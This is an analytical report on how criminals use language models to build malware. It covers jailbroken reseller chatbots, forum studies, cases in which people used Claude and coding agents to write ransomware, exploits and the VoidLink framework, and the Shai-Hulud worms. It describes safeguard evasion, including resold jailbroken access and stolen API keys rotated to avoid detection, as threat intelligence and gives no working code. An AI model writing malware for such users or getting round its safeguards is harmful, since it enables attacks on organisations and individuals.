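| WormGPT (February 2025) | An uncensored chatbot | Grok | A phishing email and a script to steal passwords |
| Xanthorox (2024) | Custom-built models on private servers, $300 a month | Gemini and other commercial products | Two good programs, but no internet access or knowledge of recent flaws |
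| KawaiiGPT (2025) | A custom-built model, free | Not established | Basic scripts, a phishing email and a ransom note |
| WormGPT 4 (2025) | AI "without boundaries", $50 a month or $220 for life | Undisclosed | A simple file-encrypting script and a ransom note |

None of the researchers who examined these products traced a real attack to any of them. That is only weak evidence that no such attacks happened, because researchers can seldom tell from finished malware which chatbot its author used. Claims about the harm these products cause therefore rest on what they produced in tests and how many people showed interest in them.

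Most of the evidence on the later chatbots comes from companies that sell security products or services. Simonovich's report recommends Cato's products by name, Trend Micro's mentions a filter it sells for detecting malicious requests to chatbots, and Unit 42's advertises a security assessment. This is no reason to doubt that the chatbots wrote the code the companies describe. Trend Micro's finding that Xanthorox was "somewhat underwhelming" is especially credible because it makes the threat look smaller. Claims about what beginners can now do are more doubtful, because none of these companies tested them and they help sell security products.

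### Products on sale in 2026

Sellers were still repackaging mainstream models in 2026. According to research by the security company ThreatDown, described in Todd's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims*, a chatbot called Kriminal that promises "no filters, no guardrails" resells access to Grok. Its website appears in Google's search results and lists five price levels, so customers don't need to know how to use criminal forums.

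MessiahGPT, another 2026 product, is much cheaper than the original WormGPT. Its sellers market it for making ransomware, phishing kits and other malware, according to *‘MessiahGPT’ AI Service Promises Ransomware, Phishing Kits, and Malware* (Ticong, 2026), which reports on research by the security company Trellix. *ChatGPT для плохих парней* ("ChatGPT for bad guys") (Antipov, 2026) gives the price as eight dollars a month and says that the service has made it easier to get into cybercrime. A low price makes such a tool easier to try, but people without money could already use free ones like KawaiiGPT.

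Sophos' *Devil's advocate?* claims that Luciferus, a subscription service, lowers the technical barrier to making malware because it has no restrictions. Markovic (2026), in *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum*, reports that Sophos found Luciferus could generate malware. Most of the services that Lin and colleagues tested in 2023 could too. Showing that Luciferus lowers the barrier would require evidence that buyers used it to make malware they couldn't otherwise have made or bought.

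Darknet sellers have begun passing off ordinary models as special AI for hacking, according to *В даркнете начали продавать нейросети под видом специального ИИ для взломов* (2026), an article in the Russian business newspaper Vedomosti. Experts told the newspaper that customers were overpaying for normal, safe models.

### What buyers say

The forums where people discuss these products are a source of evidence that doesn't depend on sellers or security companies. Hughes and colleagues collected 97,895 AI-related discussions from November 2022 to December 2025. They read about 3,200 closely, and one of the researchers read more than 20,000 others.

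Many people asked for free access to criminal chatbots or speculated about how such tools would affect hacking. Others posted excitedly that a chatbot had been willing to discuss crime, though the conversations they shared were mostly very general. Users also complained that the tools couldn't produce usable code without a lot of expert guidance. The researchers found no significant evidence that beginners had succeeded in using them to learn hacking or make working tools. They cite an earlier study of 160 forum discussions that also found very little successful use of custom-made criminal chatbots.

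Interest in these products has been falling since early 2024. Forum members turned instead to getting mainstream models to ignore their safeguards, which became harder from late 2024. When Hughes and colleagues extended their study to July 2026, they found that forum members had widely adopted Anthropic's Claude for coding, mostly for generic work of the kind any software business might need. Beginners still complained that they couldn't get anything useful from AI tools without expertise.

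Hughes and colleagues suggest that people try these chatbots, which don't help them much, partly to feel involved in the hacking scene. Newcomers have long bought hacking tools and guides of little practical value because owning these things made them feel like hackers. If Hughes and colleagues are right, a Telegram channel's membership, even in the thousands, is a very poor guide to how much malware its members are writing.

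However, the study covers only forums that anyone can join, so it misses invitation-only groups, and people who do well with a tool may keep quiet about it. The researchers reply that if these chatbots worked, forum members would be selling guides, improvements and related services, as they do for other successful criminal tools. This is a good argument against widespread success among ordinary forum users, but a weaker one against success by a few capable people who don't want to sell anything.

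Muncaster (2026), in *Infosecurity Europe*, reports a surge in AI-powered crime tools on the dark web, drawing on Cynthia Kaiser of the security company Halcyon. This is compatible with the forum study, because the number of tools on sale can grow while few buyers get much use out of them. The number of advertisements may also exaggerate the size of the market, since Lin and colleagues found 25 advertisements but only 11 sellers, one of whom had posted 11 of the advertisements. A later academic study, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), searched three forums and found only 32 posts about models without safeguards. Twenty promoted finished applications such as WormGPT, and in the rest skilled users explained how to run such models on one's own computer.

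Criminals who run their own model do not need resellers, but doing so was not easy in early 2026. Check Point Research found that criminals of all skill levels were interested in it because they wanted privacy and feared account bans, but the results disappointed them. Forum members estimated that a good system would cost $5,000 to $50,000 and take three to 12 months to train. One seller of hacking tools concluded that a local model was "more of a burden than something productive" and that commercial models were still useful despite their restrictions. Better downloadable models could quickly make these complaints out of date.

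### What a reseller adds to the model

A reseller adds almost no knowledge to a model. Sancho and colleagues concluded that Xanthorox was only as strong as its underlying model, and Google reports that criminals struggle to develop models of their own. The customer mainly gets a model that refuses less often. The seller may also promise anonymity, but Sancho and colleagues point out that Xanthorox's customers could not check that promise.

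Customers may also get less than the original model offers. Sancho and colleagues inferred from the length of text Xanthorox could handle that it used an early version of Gemini Pro, which was already out of date. They suspected that its developer had left out internet access because Google might notice customers visiting criminal websites. Services like this can also stop working suddenly if the model's owner closes their accounts.

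These chatbots are usually not worth the money for a skilled programmer. Much of the code in malware is ordinary code that mainstream models will write for anyone, and Hughes and colleagues note that experienced coders may not need an unrestricted model. Resellers offer more to a beginner like the hypothetical Marek. If a mainstream chatbot refuses to help him and he can't set up a model himself, Kriminal or MessiahGPT might write him a script that he couldn't have written alone. None of the tests compared such a script with the finished kit he could buy instead.

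Resellers still matter for judging safeguards because they sell unskilled people a way around them for a few dollars a month. Unskilled people are the group that Halstead and Righetti's respondents expected safeguards to hold back. Judging by the forum study, resellers have had only a small effect so far.

The services sold in 2023 failed to write working exploits largely because their underlying models couldn't. Sellers can improve their products immediately by switching to a better model, as long as its safeguards can still be defeated. Tests of the leading mainstream models are therefore a better guide than old tests of WormGPT to what these products may soon be able to do. A skilled developer made VoidLink, the most advanced malware in Check Point's review, with an ordinary commercial coding tool rather than a criminal chatbot.

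## Malware makers with little programming skill

The people who tested criminal chatbots were security professionals, so their tests could not show what a beginner could do with one. Better evidence comes from a few documented cases in which people who seemed to have little programming skill made malware with a model's help. The most detailed cases involve a ransomware seller in the UK, a ransomware group called FunkSec, an unemployed man in Japan and a French-speaking political activist.

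### A ransomware seller who relied on Claude

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes someone in the UK who began selling ransomware on criminal forums by January 2025. This person, whom the company calls GTG-5004, used Anthropic's model, Claude, to develop, market and distribute it. The ransomware alone cost $400, and a full kit with a web console and tools for controlling infected computers cost $800. The most expensive item, at $1,200, was a program for disguising Windows software from antivirus products.

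According to Anthropic, the ransomware could encrypt files on local drives and shared network folders, and it deleted the backup copies that Windows keeps. The seller began with basic encryption, then kept prompting Claude to add features that hindered analysis and, later, tools for controlling infected machines.

Anthropic concluded that the seller "does not appear capable" of writing the encryption, the anti-analysis features or the code that manipulates the inner workings of Windows without Claude. The seller also seemed unable to fix problems alone. If so, this is a clear case of a language model enabling someone to make malware they could not have made without help. Anthropic describes the seller carefully but is much less careful in its conclusions, where it writes that AI "has effectively removed" the technical barrier to developing ransomware.

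Outsiders can't check the judgement about the seller's ability. Anthropic published screenshots of the sales posts and a long list of the product's features, but nothing from the seller's conversations with Claude. The same report gives more detail about North Korean IT workers who used Claude to hold down programming jobs at Western companies, including examples of their questions, which it labels as simulated. One asks how to check whether a programming language is installed, which a professional programmer would normally know. Anthropic may well have seen similar questions from the ransomware seller, but it didn't publish any.

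In a third case, Anthropic found a Russian-speaking developer who knew a lot about the inner workings of Windows but relied heavily on Claude to write malware. Anthropic used the label "no-code malware" for both this developer and the ransomware seller. Skilled programmers also use models to write code, so heavy reliance on Claude doesn't by itself show that someone couldn't program.

It is also unclear whether the seller's product hurt anyone. Anthropic calls the ransomware capable but doesn't identify any buyers or victims.

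### FunkSec

The ransomware group FunkSec appeared in late 2024 and claimed 13 victims on 4 December, according to Cyber Daily's *Inside FunkSec, the self-taught hacker supported by AI code* (2025). By the end of the month it had claimed over 85, more than any other ransomware group. Check Point Research's *FunkSec* (2025) concludes that an inexperienced author, probably in Algeria, developed the group's ransomware with help from AI.

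The code shows signs of inexperience. The program ran the same functions repeatedly for no apparent reason, and its routine for encrypting folders appeared in five places. The author also seems to have uploaded most versions of the ransomware and part of its source code to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning site where researchers could find them. One member of the group, who called himself El Farado, asked on a forum what hackers do with leaked data, but he mostly promoted the group, so his question is weak evidence about the skill of whoever wrote the code.

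Check Point inferred that FunkSec used AI mainly from the comments in its code, which were in perfect English, while the group's members wrote very basic English elsewhere. The group also linked its ransomware to AI in its own posts, but Check Point thinks the members had probably given a model the source code and published its reply. That would show that a model explained the ransomware, not that it wrote it. The evidence that a model wrote some of FunkSec's code is reasonable, but nobody outside the group knows how much it wrote.

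The ransomware worked, as far as Check Point could tell from its code. It encrypted files on every drive, and its author released new versions days apart. When one version was uploaded to VirusTotal, only three antivirus products detected it.

The list of victims is much less reliable. Many of the files that FunkSec leaked came from earlier political hacking campaigns, and the group sometimes demanded as little as $10,000, an unusually low ransom. Some of the claimed victims may never have encountered the ransomware, since the group was announcing breaches before it offered ransomware of its own. Several people linked to FunkSec had been involved in political hacking before, so not all of them were new to attacking computers.

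### The conviction in Japan and later arrests

The best evidence of low skill comes from a court case. In October 2024 the Tokyo District Court convicted Ryuki Hayashi, a 25-year-old from Kawasaki, of using generative AI to create a computer virus. The judge sentenced him to three years in prison, suspended for four years. Prosecutors had asked for a four-year sentence (Dissent, 2024, *In legal first, Japan convicts man of abusing AI to generate ransomware*).

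Hayashi had no programming experience, according to La Nación (2024), and had never worked in IT, according to Trend Micro's Japanese-language discussion of the case, *生成AIでランサムウェアを作成した容疑者の摘発事例を考察* (2024). The Japan News' *Japanese arrested for creating virus using generative AI systems* (2024) reports that in March 2023, about four months after ChatGPT's release, he questioned several AI systems and combined their answers. He said it took him less than six hours, according to Protos' *Japanese man sentenced to 3 years after creating crypto ransomware with AI*. He told police he had wanted to make money and "thought I could do anything if I asked AI".

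Hayashi obtained source code for encrypting files and displaying a demand for cryptocurrency. He reportedly never used it, and none of these reports describes a test of whether it worked. The case is good evidence that, even in early 2023, someone who couldn't program got a model to write something resembling ransomware. He would also have needed a way into victims' computers, so the case is poor evidence that he could have carried out an attack.

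Newer cases from Japan and South Korea are arrests, not convictions. In February 2025 Japanese police arrested three school students who had allegedly broken into a mobile phone company's system with a program they had written themselves. Trend Micro reports that the students used AI to work more efficiently and make the program faster, so AI seems to have sped up work they could already do.

In July 2026 police rearrested a 15-year-old on suspicion of using ChatGPT to write a program that cancelled about 46,000 memberships of a video streaming service, according to TechNews' *AI 犯罪年齡下探！日本 15 歲少年用 ChatGPT 寫惡意程式，強制 4.6 萬人自動退會萬代串流會員* (2026). If the allegation is true, the program worked. But the suspect's age doesn't show how skilled he is, since plenty of 15-year-olds can program.

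A suspect who did not study IT may still know how to hack, as a case from Seoul shows. In October 2026 police announced the arrest of seven people accused of stealing 8.2 million personal records. The alleged ringleader had studied arts and sport, but he had learned to hack while working at a security company, where he carried out mock attacks, according to The Korea Times' *Cybercrime ring busted over AI-powered data theft targeting hospitals, businesses* (2026). Because the alleged ringleader had not studied IT, 유 (2026), in *‘누구나 해킹’ 현실화… 비전공자가 AI로 개인정보 820만건 탈취*, presented the case as proof that anyone can now hack.

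The Seoul case concerns break-ins, not malware writing, but it allows an unusual comparison of the same person before and after he adopted AI. The group allegedly broke into about 90 organisations in 13 months. *南韓首偵AI輔助駭客案 七人遭捕竊逾800萬筆個資* (何, 2026) reports that 60 of those break-ins came in the last 44 days, after the ringleader started using a coding agent and an automated system for testing security. The rate rose from two or three organisations a month to about 40. AI may not account for all of the increase, since he could have improved in other ways or chosen easier targets. On the police's account, the case is strong evidence that AI sped up his break-ins, but it doesn't show that AI enabled him to start, since he was already breaking in before he used it.

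### The lone hacktivist

In spring 2026 a French-speaking activist attacked European political parties, media organisations, think tanks and the software companies that served them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) calls this person GTG-50029. Anthropic tracked 42 targets and found that the activist had broken into at least 14. One was a platform for managing political campaigns, from which the activist took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions.

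Unlike Hayashi, this person did a great deal of harm with software built with a model's help. With Claude, they wrote and debugged an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a common program for running websites, and it worked on at least four victims' sites. The exploit gave the attacker an administrator's account on a website. An elite exploit gives control over the underlying machine, but this one is still much harder to make than a script for encrypting files. They also built a search engine for tens of millions of rows of stolen personal data, so that people could look up supporters of a political movement by name.

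Anthropic presents the case as an example of AI turning low-level hacktivists into serious threats, and claims more generally that attackers no longer need to be highly skilled to carry out sophisticated attacks. But it gives no information about this person's job, training or earlier attacks, so readers can't tell how skilled the person was before using AI.

Some details suggest an experienced developer. The activist accessed Claude with stolen keys and had built a program to find them. They set up a test environment for the exploit, divided work among several AI agents and had them check findings from different models. The search engine had its own automated tests. A beginner would be unlikely to think of all this, though a coding agent might have suggested much of it. The activist could also have written the key-finding program with another model. On the published evidence, GTG-50029 seems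 at least as likely to be a good programmer whom Claude made much faster as a beginner whom Claude made dangerous.

| Case | Skill beforehand | The model's share | Did the product work? | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-5004 | Very little, in Anthropic's judgement | Apparently all the difficult code | Anthropic calls it capable | No victims identified |
| FunkSec | Apparently little | Probably some of the code; amount unknown | Yes, though the code was clumsy | More than 85 claimed victims, many of them doubtful |
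| Hayashi | No programming experience | Supplied the code, which he put together | No published test | None; he reportedly never used it |
| GTG-50029 | Unknown | Helped write the exploit and other tools, and carried out parts of the attacks | Yes | Break-ins at no fewer than 14 organisations, with large thefts of data |

Nobody who investigated these cases describes malware that could spread between systems by itself. GTG-5004's ransomware reached shared network folders, but encrypting a shared folder does not infect the other computers that use it. Anthropic also lists a feature that inserted the malware into other program files, as a computer virus does, but does not report that the malware spread this way. These cases therefore provide no direct evidence that models let beginners write worms.

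### What they could have done without a model

Beginners could get ransomware long before language models could write it. Ransomware groups commonly give their malware to affiliates, who carry out the attacks. One affiliate, Artem Stryzhak, pleaded guilty in the US to conspiracy to commit computer fraud. The operators of the Nefilim ransomware gave him malware and other resources, according to SecurityWeek's *Ukrainian Nefilim Ransomware Affiliate Pleads Guilty in US* (2025). Hayashi wanted to make money, so joining such a group might have served him better than writing his own program, if a group would have accepted him.

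He could also have started from public source code. Check Point Research traced a ransomware program called Yurei to an open-source project. Yurei encrypts files on every drive and then waits for network drives to encrypt as well. Its developers hadn't tried to disguise the code. Someone with no programming experience might still struggle to turn public code into a working program. A model could help with that, but this would be a much smaller contribution than writing ransomware from nothing.

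A third option was to get help from other people. The U.S. Department of Justice says that Oleksii Lytvynenko, a member of the Conti ransomware group, joined a team in which others directed him to work on a piece of malware. He had joined Conti by September 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. *Conti Hacker Who Built Malware and Attacked Victims Gets Four-Year Sentence* (Paganini, 2026) describes him as a lawyer. He may have known how to program before he joined, so his case doesn't show that gangs were already turning beginners into malware developers.

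These alternatives weaken the case for entry most for Hayashi and least for GTG-5004. Someone who wants to sell ransomware needs their own product, and affiliates can't sell the malware that others lend them. GTG-5004 could have adapted public code, but antivirus companies can read that code too, so it would probably have needed changes that the seller apparently couldn't make. If a programmer had charged a hypothetical $5,000, the seller would have had to sell 13 copies of the $400 ransomware to recover the fee. Without Claude, the business might not have been worth starting.

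FunkSec falls somewhere in between. The group could have taken the first version of its ransomware from public code, but releasing a new version every few days required a programmer. A language model may have helped a programmer with little skill keep up that pace.

The activist's WordPress exploit would have been the hardest product to get elsewhere. Nobody had documented the flaw, so there was probably no kit to buy or code to copy. But the activist's level of skill is also the least certain. Hayashi, whose lack of skill is best documented, made the product that was easiest to get elsewhere.

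If GTG-5004's product worked, it could also benefit customers who never used a model and would not appear in any AI company's records. A customer could buy it for $400, less than half the price that Halstead and Righetti give for such software.

### What account logs can reveal about ability

The most useful sign of low ability in a company's logs is that a user repeatedly gets stuck on errors a programmer would fix in a minute. Anthropic said that GTG-5004 couldn't fix problems without help, which suggests the company saw something like this. Logs can also show skill, for example when a user corrects the model's mistakes or specifies exactly how a difficult function should work.

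The absence of such signs is harder to interpret. An expert in a hurry might accept whatever Claude writes and so look much like a beginner. Users may also do the parts they understand without Claude and use it only for the rest, in which case their logs would make them look less capable than they are.

Companies can fill some of these gaps with outside evidence. Anthropic found the Russian-speaking developer's malware on VirusTotal within two hours of Claude writing it, which suggested somebody was already using it. In the 2026 report, the company identified two members of a Chinese-speaking hacking group as university students of computing and communications, one of whom had interned at a security company. It published nothing comparable about the background of GTG-5004 or GTG-50029.

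In its 2026 report, Anthropic defines uplift as how much more harm someone caused with AI than they would have caused without it. Even complete records would cover only what people did with Claude, so Anthropic has to estimate what they would have done without AI. It also compares AI with no AI, which leaves out kits, public code and accomplices.

Stolen access makes it harder to judge a user's programming skill. The activist ran the campaign for a month entirely on keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, switching between them so that the requests blended in with the owners' own. An ordinary account's history might have shown whether the activist learned to program over several months or already had the skill, but the histories of these accounts were those of their owners.

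## VoidLink, malware built quickly by one skilled developer

VoidLink is a set of tools for controlling Linux computers, especially cloud servers, after an attacker has broken in. It steals passwords, hides its activity and lets the attacker manage many infected machines from a web page. Its developer apparently had a coding agent write almost all of it, then accidentally exposed the project's files. The files show in unusual detail how a capable malware author used a model.

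An operator has to direct VoidLink's spread, so it is not a worm. However, one of its more than 30 optional modules is a small worm that tries to log in to other computers listed on the infected machine. None of the companies that analysed VoidLink reports an outbreak caused by this module.

### From a team to one developer

Check Point Research found the first samples of VoidLink in December 2025 and published its analysis, *Unveiling VoidLink*, on 13 January 2026. The analysis refers to "developers" who were proficient in several programming languages and knew a great deal about operating system internals. The company later wrote that it had at first thought VoidLink was built by a coordinated team working for months.

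Three days after that first analysis, the cloud security company Sysdig suggested that VoidLink's author had used AI. Its *VoidLink threat analysis* (2026) put the probability at 70 to 80 per cent, citing oddly uniform formatting and placeholder names such as "John Doe". Sysdig thought a skilled developer had designed VoidLink and used a model to write the routine code.

Check Point then discovered that the developer had left a folder open on a server. The folder held source code, plans, test reports and notes that the coding agent had saved automatically. On 20 January Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026) concluded that AI had written almost all of the malware, "likely under the direction of a single individual". Sysdig had already spotted AI's role from the code, though the code alone had not shown how much of the work the model did. Check Point Research's later claim that AI's role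 was invisible until the leak is therefore not quite right.

### What the project files show

The developer used TRAE SOLO, a paid coding agent from the Chinese technology company ByteDance, and probably began in late November 2025. The developer gave the agent some guidelines and a small amount of existing code, had it write a detailed plan, and then had it write the program. The earliest plan, dated 27 November, sets out 20 weeks of work for three teams. The files as a whole present the project as a 30-week effort.

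A test report dated 4 December, one week after that plan, records a working program with more than 88,000 lines of code. Somebody had already uploaded a compiled version to VirusTotal, which gives the date some outside support. Check Point Research had also watched VoidLink gain features much faster than scheduled.

The code followed the plan's rules so closely that Check Point had little doubt the agent had worked from them. Its analysts then repeated the coding stage by giving the leaked plans to a model in the ordinary version of TRAE. The model's code resembled VoidLink's in structure and content.

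The experiment is good evidence that a model could write this kind of code from these plans. But the analysts skipped the design stage, so they didn't test whether a model could have produced the plans from the developer's first notes. They also don't report finishing the whole framework or say how long their version took. And they were experts, so their success is a poor guide to how a beginner would do.

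The files are weaker evidence that only one person was involved. A model wrote the schedule, so the three teams in it aren't evidence of a real team, but two or three people could still have shared the work. Check Point published no direct evidence of how many people took part, yet it became more confident over time that there was only one. By July, Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) had dropped the word "likely" and credited one developer.

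### An earlier version and its victims

In January, Check Point knew of no infections. The following month, *New threat actor, UAT-9921, leverages VoidLink framework in campaigns* (Boyd, Malhotra and colleagues, 2026), a report from Cisco's threat research team, Talos, described several victims, mostly technology companies but also some financial firms. The attacks ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Talos thinks the attackers have been active since at least 2019, though they haven't always used VoidLink.

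People used VoidLink against real organisations, but Talos could not rule out that the break-ins were part of authorised security exercises. VoidLink records its operators' actions and gives different users different levels of access, which would be useful to a team under legal supervision.

The first victims were attacked at least eight weeks before the date of the first plan. Talos suggests that the early attacks used version 1.0 and that the leaked plans were for version 2.0. If so, the week of development produced a rewrite of a program that already worked, and the developer would have known which features were useful and which problems to expect. Check Point's files are consistent with this because they mention existing code, although Check Point calls that code minimal and thinks the agent rewrote all of it.

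Nobody has published how long version 1.0 took or whether a model helped write it. Talos refers to a development time of around two months and thinks a small team would have struggled to work that fast without AI.

### What other analysts found in the code

The best independent check is Elastic Security Labs' *Illuminating VoidLink*, which examines separately leaked source code for VoidLink's rootkits, the parts that hide it deep inside the operating system. Elastic, which sells security products, attributes this code to the same Chinese-speaking developer or group. It agrees with Check Point that the malware is sophisticated and says it has rarely seen the rootkits' design in real attacks. It also agrees that a model wrote much of the code, partly because the comments explain things an experienced programmer would find too obvious to mention.

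The files Elastic analyzed show a lot of trial and error, including at least four generations of the rootkit and ten successive attempts at one component. Elastic doesn't date these versions and takes the one-week figure from Check Point, so its analysis supports the claims about quality and AI authorship but not the claim about speed. Elastic also infers, partly from two internet addresses in the files, that the operator used the rootkits on real targets. But its table lists both addresses as the operator's, so they don't identify any victims.

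Downing, in *VoidLink*, an analysis for the security company Ontinue, considered the program capable but found misnumbered steps and leftover debugging messages in it. He concluded that its author had hardly checked the model's work. But in January Check Point had already listed the file he examined and described many of its samples as unfinished, and leftover debugging messages are normal in unfinished software.

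Some of the code was useless, however. Check Point Research lists one module that does nothing and another that wouldn't have worked.

### How much work the model saved

The figure of 88,000 lines is a poor measure of the labour behind VoidLink. *The AI Era's Lines of Code* (2026) explains that companies began counting lines because it was easy, and continued because a program's size is loosely related to the effort behind it. That relationship is much looser when a model writes the code. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) found that models' fixes were consistently longer on average than human fixes for the same problems. One organisation described in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents* (2026) went from about four million lines of code a year to a projected 15 million a month, and could not work out what the extra code was worth.

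A rough calculation suggests that VoidLink's size is unremarkable for a coding agent. *SWE-chat* (2026), which studied how real users work with these agents, found that "vibe coding" sessions, where the user leaves the coding to the agent, took a median of 10.7 minutes for every 100 lines that users kept. At that rate, VoidLink's 88,000 lines would take about 157 hours, or just under a week of continuous running. The number of lines therefore mostly reflects how long the agent ran, and a person might have done the same job in far fewer lines.

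The 30-week schedule isn't a reliable measure either. A model wrote it for teams that probably didn't exist, and nobody tested it against real programmers. *Can LLMs Perceive Time* (Garikaparthi, 2026) found that models overestimated how long their own tasks would take by four to seven times, and by five to ten times for tasks with many steps. This shows that models can give precise estimates with little basis, though a schedule for humans won't necessarily be too long by the same amount.

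Models also tend to estimate that people work slowly. In *AgentTime* (2026), two recent models estimated that a skilled human would need about three or four times as long as they would, and roughly ten times as long on long tasks. These figures are the models' guesses, not measurements of how long people took.

The example below shows how much the estimated labor depends on the schedule. Suppose each of the three teams would have had two members. If the schedule is accurate, the project would have needed 6 people for 30 weeks, or 180 person-weeks. If the schedule is five times too long, the project would have needed 36 person-weeks. The last row also replaces Check Point's one week with Talos's two months, or about nine weeks. The team size and the factor of five are invented for illustration.

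| Assumption | Work needed without a model | Time the developer spent | Labour saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| The schedule is accurate | 180 person-weeks | 1 week | 180-fold |
| The schedule is five times too long | 36 person-weeks | 1 week | 36-fold |
| The schedule is five times too long and development took two months | 36 person-weeks | 9 weeks | 4-fold |

The malware is the same in every row, but the estimated speedup falls from 180-fold to fourfold. Even a fourfold speedup would be large, since it would cut eight months of work to two.

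The schedule also matters for judging whether the model replaced a team. A determined developer might spend eight months alone on a 36-person-week project. A 180-person-week project would take one person almost three and a half years, so most people would need colleagues.

### What the developer already knew

Nobody has publicly identified the developer, so the evidence of skill is indirect, and analysts disagree about it. Sysdig saw deep knowledge of the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) and signs of experience with simulated attacks. Elastic Security Labs concluded that "operators with moderate Linux knowledge" could use an AI assistant to make rootkits like VoidLink's, which once required years of experience.

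Sysdig and Elastic drew opposite conclusions from the comments in the code. Sysdig thought they were too technically precise to be machine-translated and treated them as a sign of human expertise, while Elastic thought they read like a model's tutorial. Neither reading reveals much about the developer, because a model can supply precise facts about the kernel to a novice and may explain the obvious even to an expert. Sysdig also assumed that the developer had designed VoidLink's architecture, but files that Check Point later found suggest that the agent worked out much of it from an outline.

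The developer's work without the model is more informative. They supplied the original outline and code, tested the rootkits on several versions of Linux, and made them work with other attack tools. If the same person was behind version 1.0, they had already produced malware that worked on real networks. Cisco Talos found that the attackers had some of VoidLink's source code, so the developer may have been part of, or close to, a group with years of experience.

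This evidence makes it likely that the developer was skilled. Check Point Research attributes the result to deep security knowledge combined with disciplined use of the agent, which most forum users lack. It also contrasts VoidLink with FunkSec, whose author seemed inexperienced.

VoidLink is therefore good evidence that a language model sped up the developer's work, although nobody knows by how much. The model may also have made part of the work possible. If Elastic is right, the developer understood what a rootkit should do but couldn't have written the kernel code alone.

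### Whether one person replaced a team

Eli Smadja of Check Point told The Hacker News (2026) that a single actor had done in days what "previously required coordinated teams and significant resources". The best evidence for this is that Check Point's analysts, who study malware for a living, mistakenly thought a team had written VoidLink. But they based that judgement on how long such software used to take to write, and they didn't know about the earlier version. One person with an agent probably did work that would normally have taken several people. The claim that this person did it from scratch in a week is much more doubtful.

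Without a model, the developer could have kept using version 1.0 or switched to an existing framework. Cisco Talos names several, including Cobalt Strike. It considers VoidLink's individual modules fairly standard but calls the framework as a whole a giant leap. The model may therefore have saved a lot of work while adding much less to what the attackers could do to their victims.

An agent that replaces a team could still increase the number of people who can build advanced malware, as well as speed up those who already can. A lone expert may understand every part of a project but never finish it, because it would take years and hiring help is expensive and risky. If an agent does the work of the missing team, the expert can finish the project.

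Halstead and Righetti's respondents thought that, given an elite exploit, a team of experienced hackers was much more likely to finish a destructive worm than a professional working alone. VoidLink suggests that a model could narrow that gap. But none of the companies that studied VoidLink reports finding an elite exploit in it, so the case is not evidence that a model can help a lone developer with the hardest part, getting such an exploit.

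## The Shai-Hulud worms and the use of AI to write them

Since September 2025, a series of worms has spread among software developers by stealing the credentials they use to publish code. The first, Shai-Hulud, is named after the giant sandworms in the *Dune* novels. Later worms have borrowed its name, its method or its code. These worms are the closest thing to direct evidence about the use of AI to write worms, because analysts found signs that a language model was used to write the first one, and the criminal group behind several later ones said it had used AI.

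### How far the worms spread

Programmers build much of their software from packages of shared code, which they install from registries such as npm (for JavaScript) and PyPI (for Python). A package's maintainers hold credentials for publishing new versions, and most users install those versions without reading the code. When a developer installed an infected package, Shai-Hulud searched for these credentials and used them to publish infected versions of the developer's own packages. Anyone who installed those could spread the worm in the same way.

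Unit 42 (2025) reported that the first worm got into hundreds of packages. For the second version, in November 2025, the company instead counted malicious repositories (project folders on the code-sharing site GitHub) and found more than 25,000 across about 350 users. If this version couldn't steal anything, it tried to delete the user's files.

Unit 42 attributes four waves in April and May 2026 to TeamPCP, a group that steals data and credentials from companies and sells them. The three later waves are called Mini Shai-Hulud. One of them, on 11 May, started with TanStack, a popular set of tools for building websites. TeamPCP published 84 infected files within six minutes, and by the end of the day the worm had reached 169 npm packages, including an official one from the AI company Mistral.

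TeamPCP published the worm's source code on 12 May, so anyone could have launched the waves that followed. Unit 42 still attributes the next wave, on 19 May, to TeamPCP, but it is unsure who was behind Miasma, which hit packages from the software company Red Hat in June. A larger wave, ChainDrop, began on 4 August, according to *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026). In September, the security company Aikido found an already documented version of the worm in four new npm releases, according to *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026). *Shai-Hulud прошёл через парадный вход. Официальный Tensorlake стал червём* ("Shai-Hulud came in through the front door. The official Tensorlake became a worm"; Antipov, 2026) reports that the official Tensorlake package also carried the worm in October.

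| Wave | Date | Packages affected | Who launched it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shai-Hulud | September 2025 | Hundreds | Unclear |
| Shai-Hulud 2.0 | November 2025 | No package count | Unclear |
| "The Third Coming" | 22 April 2026 | 1 | TeamPCP |
| Mini Shai-Hulud | 29 April 2026 | 4 | TeamPCP |
| Mini Shai-Hulud | 11 May 2026 | 169 on npm, plus some on PyPI | TeamPCP |
| Mini Shai-Hulud | 19 May 2026 | 323 | TeamPCP, according to Unit 42 |
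| Miasma | 1 June 2026 | At least 32 | Uncertain |
| ChainDrop | 4 August 2026 | More than 430 | Uncertain |
| Reused version | September 2026 | 4 releases | Uncertain |
| Tensorlake | October 2026 | The official Tensorlake package | Uncertain |

The number of packages is a rough measure of a wave's size, because some packages have millions of users and others almost none. Download figures can mislead even more, as ChainDrop's "two billion monthly installs" is how often people normally install the affected packages, not how many computers ran the worm. Australian police estimate that TeamPCP's attacks may have compromised more than 1,000 organisations and let the group steal over 500,000 credentials, according to iTnews' *Two Aussies alleged to be "principal participants" of TeamPCP hacking group*.

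### Comments and emojis in the first worm

Unit 42 has moderate confidence that a language model helped write the first worm, based on comments and emojis in one script. Models often add both to their code, but many people do too, so these stylistic traces are weak evidence. They also don't show whether a model helped write the worm's other components.

How much the emojis prove depends partly on how many malware authors were already using models. Suppose that 40 per cent of the scripts models help to write contain this mix of comments and emojis, compared with 10 per cent of the scripts people write alone. If *p* is the share of authors who used a model for such scripts, the chance that a model helped write a script with these features is:

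P(model helped) = 0.4p / (0.4p + 0.1(1 − p))

| Share of authors who used a model | Chance that a model helped with this script |
|---|---|
| 20% | 50% |
| 50% | 80% |
| 80% | 94% |

These percentages are invented, but they show why two analysts could see the same emojis and reach different conclusions. By September 2025 many programmers were using models for short scripts, so Unit 42 is probably right. But if nearly everyone was using models, the fact that the worm's author did too is weak evidence about their skill.

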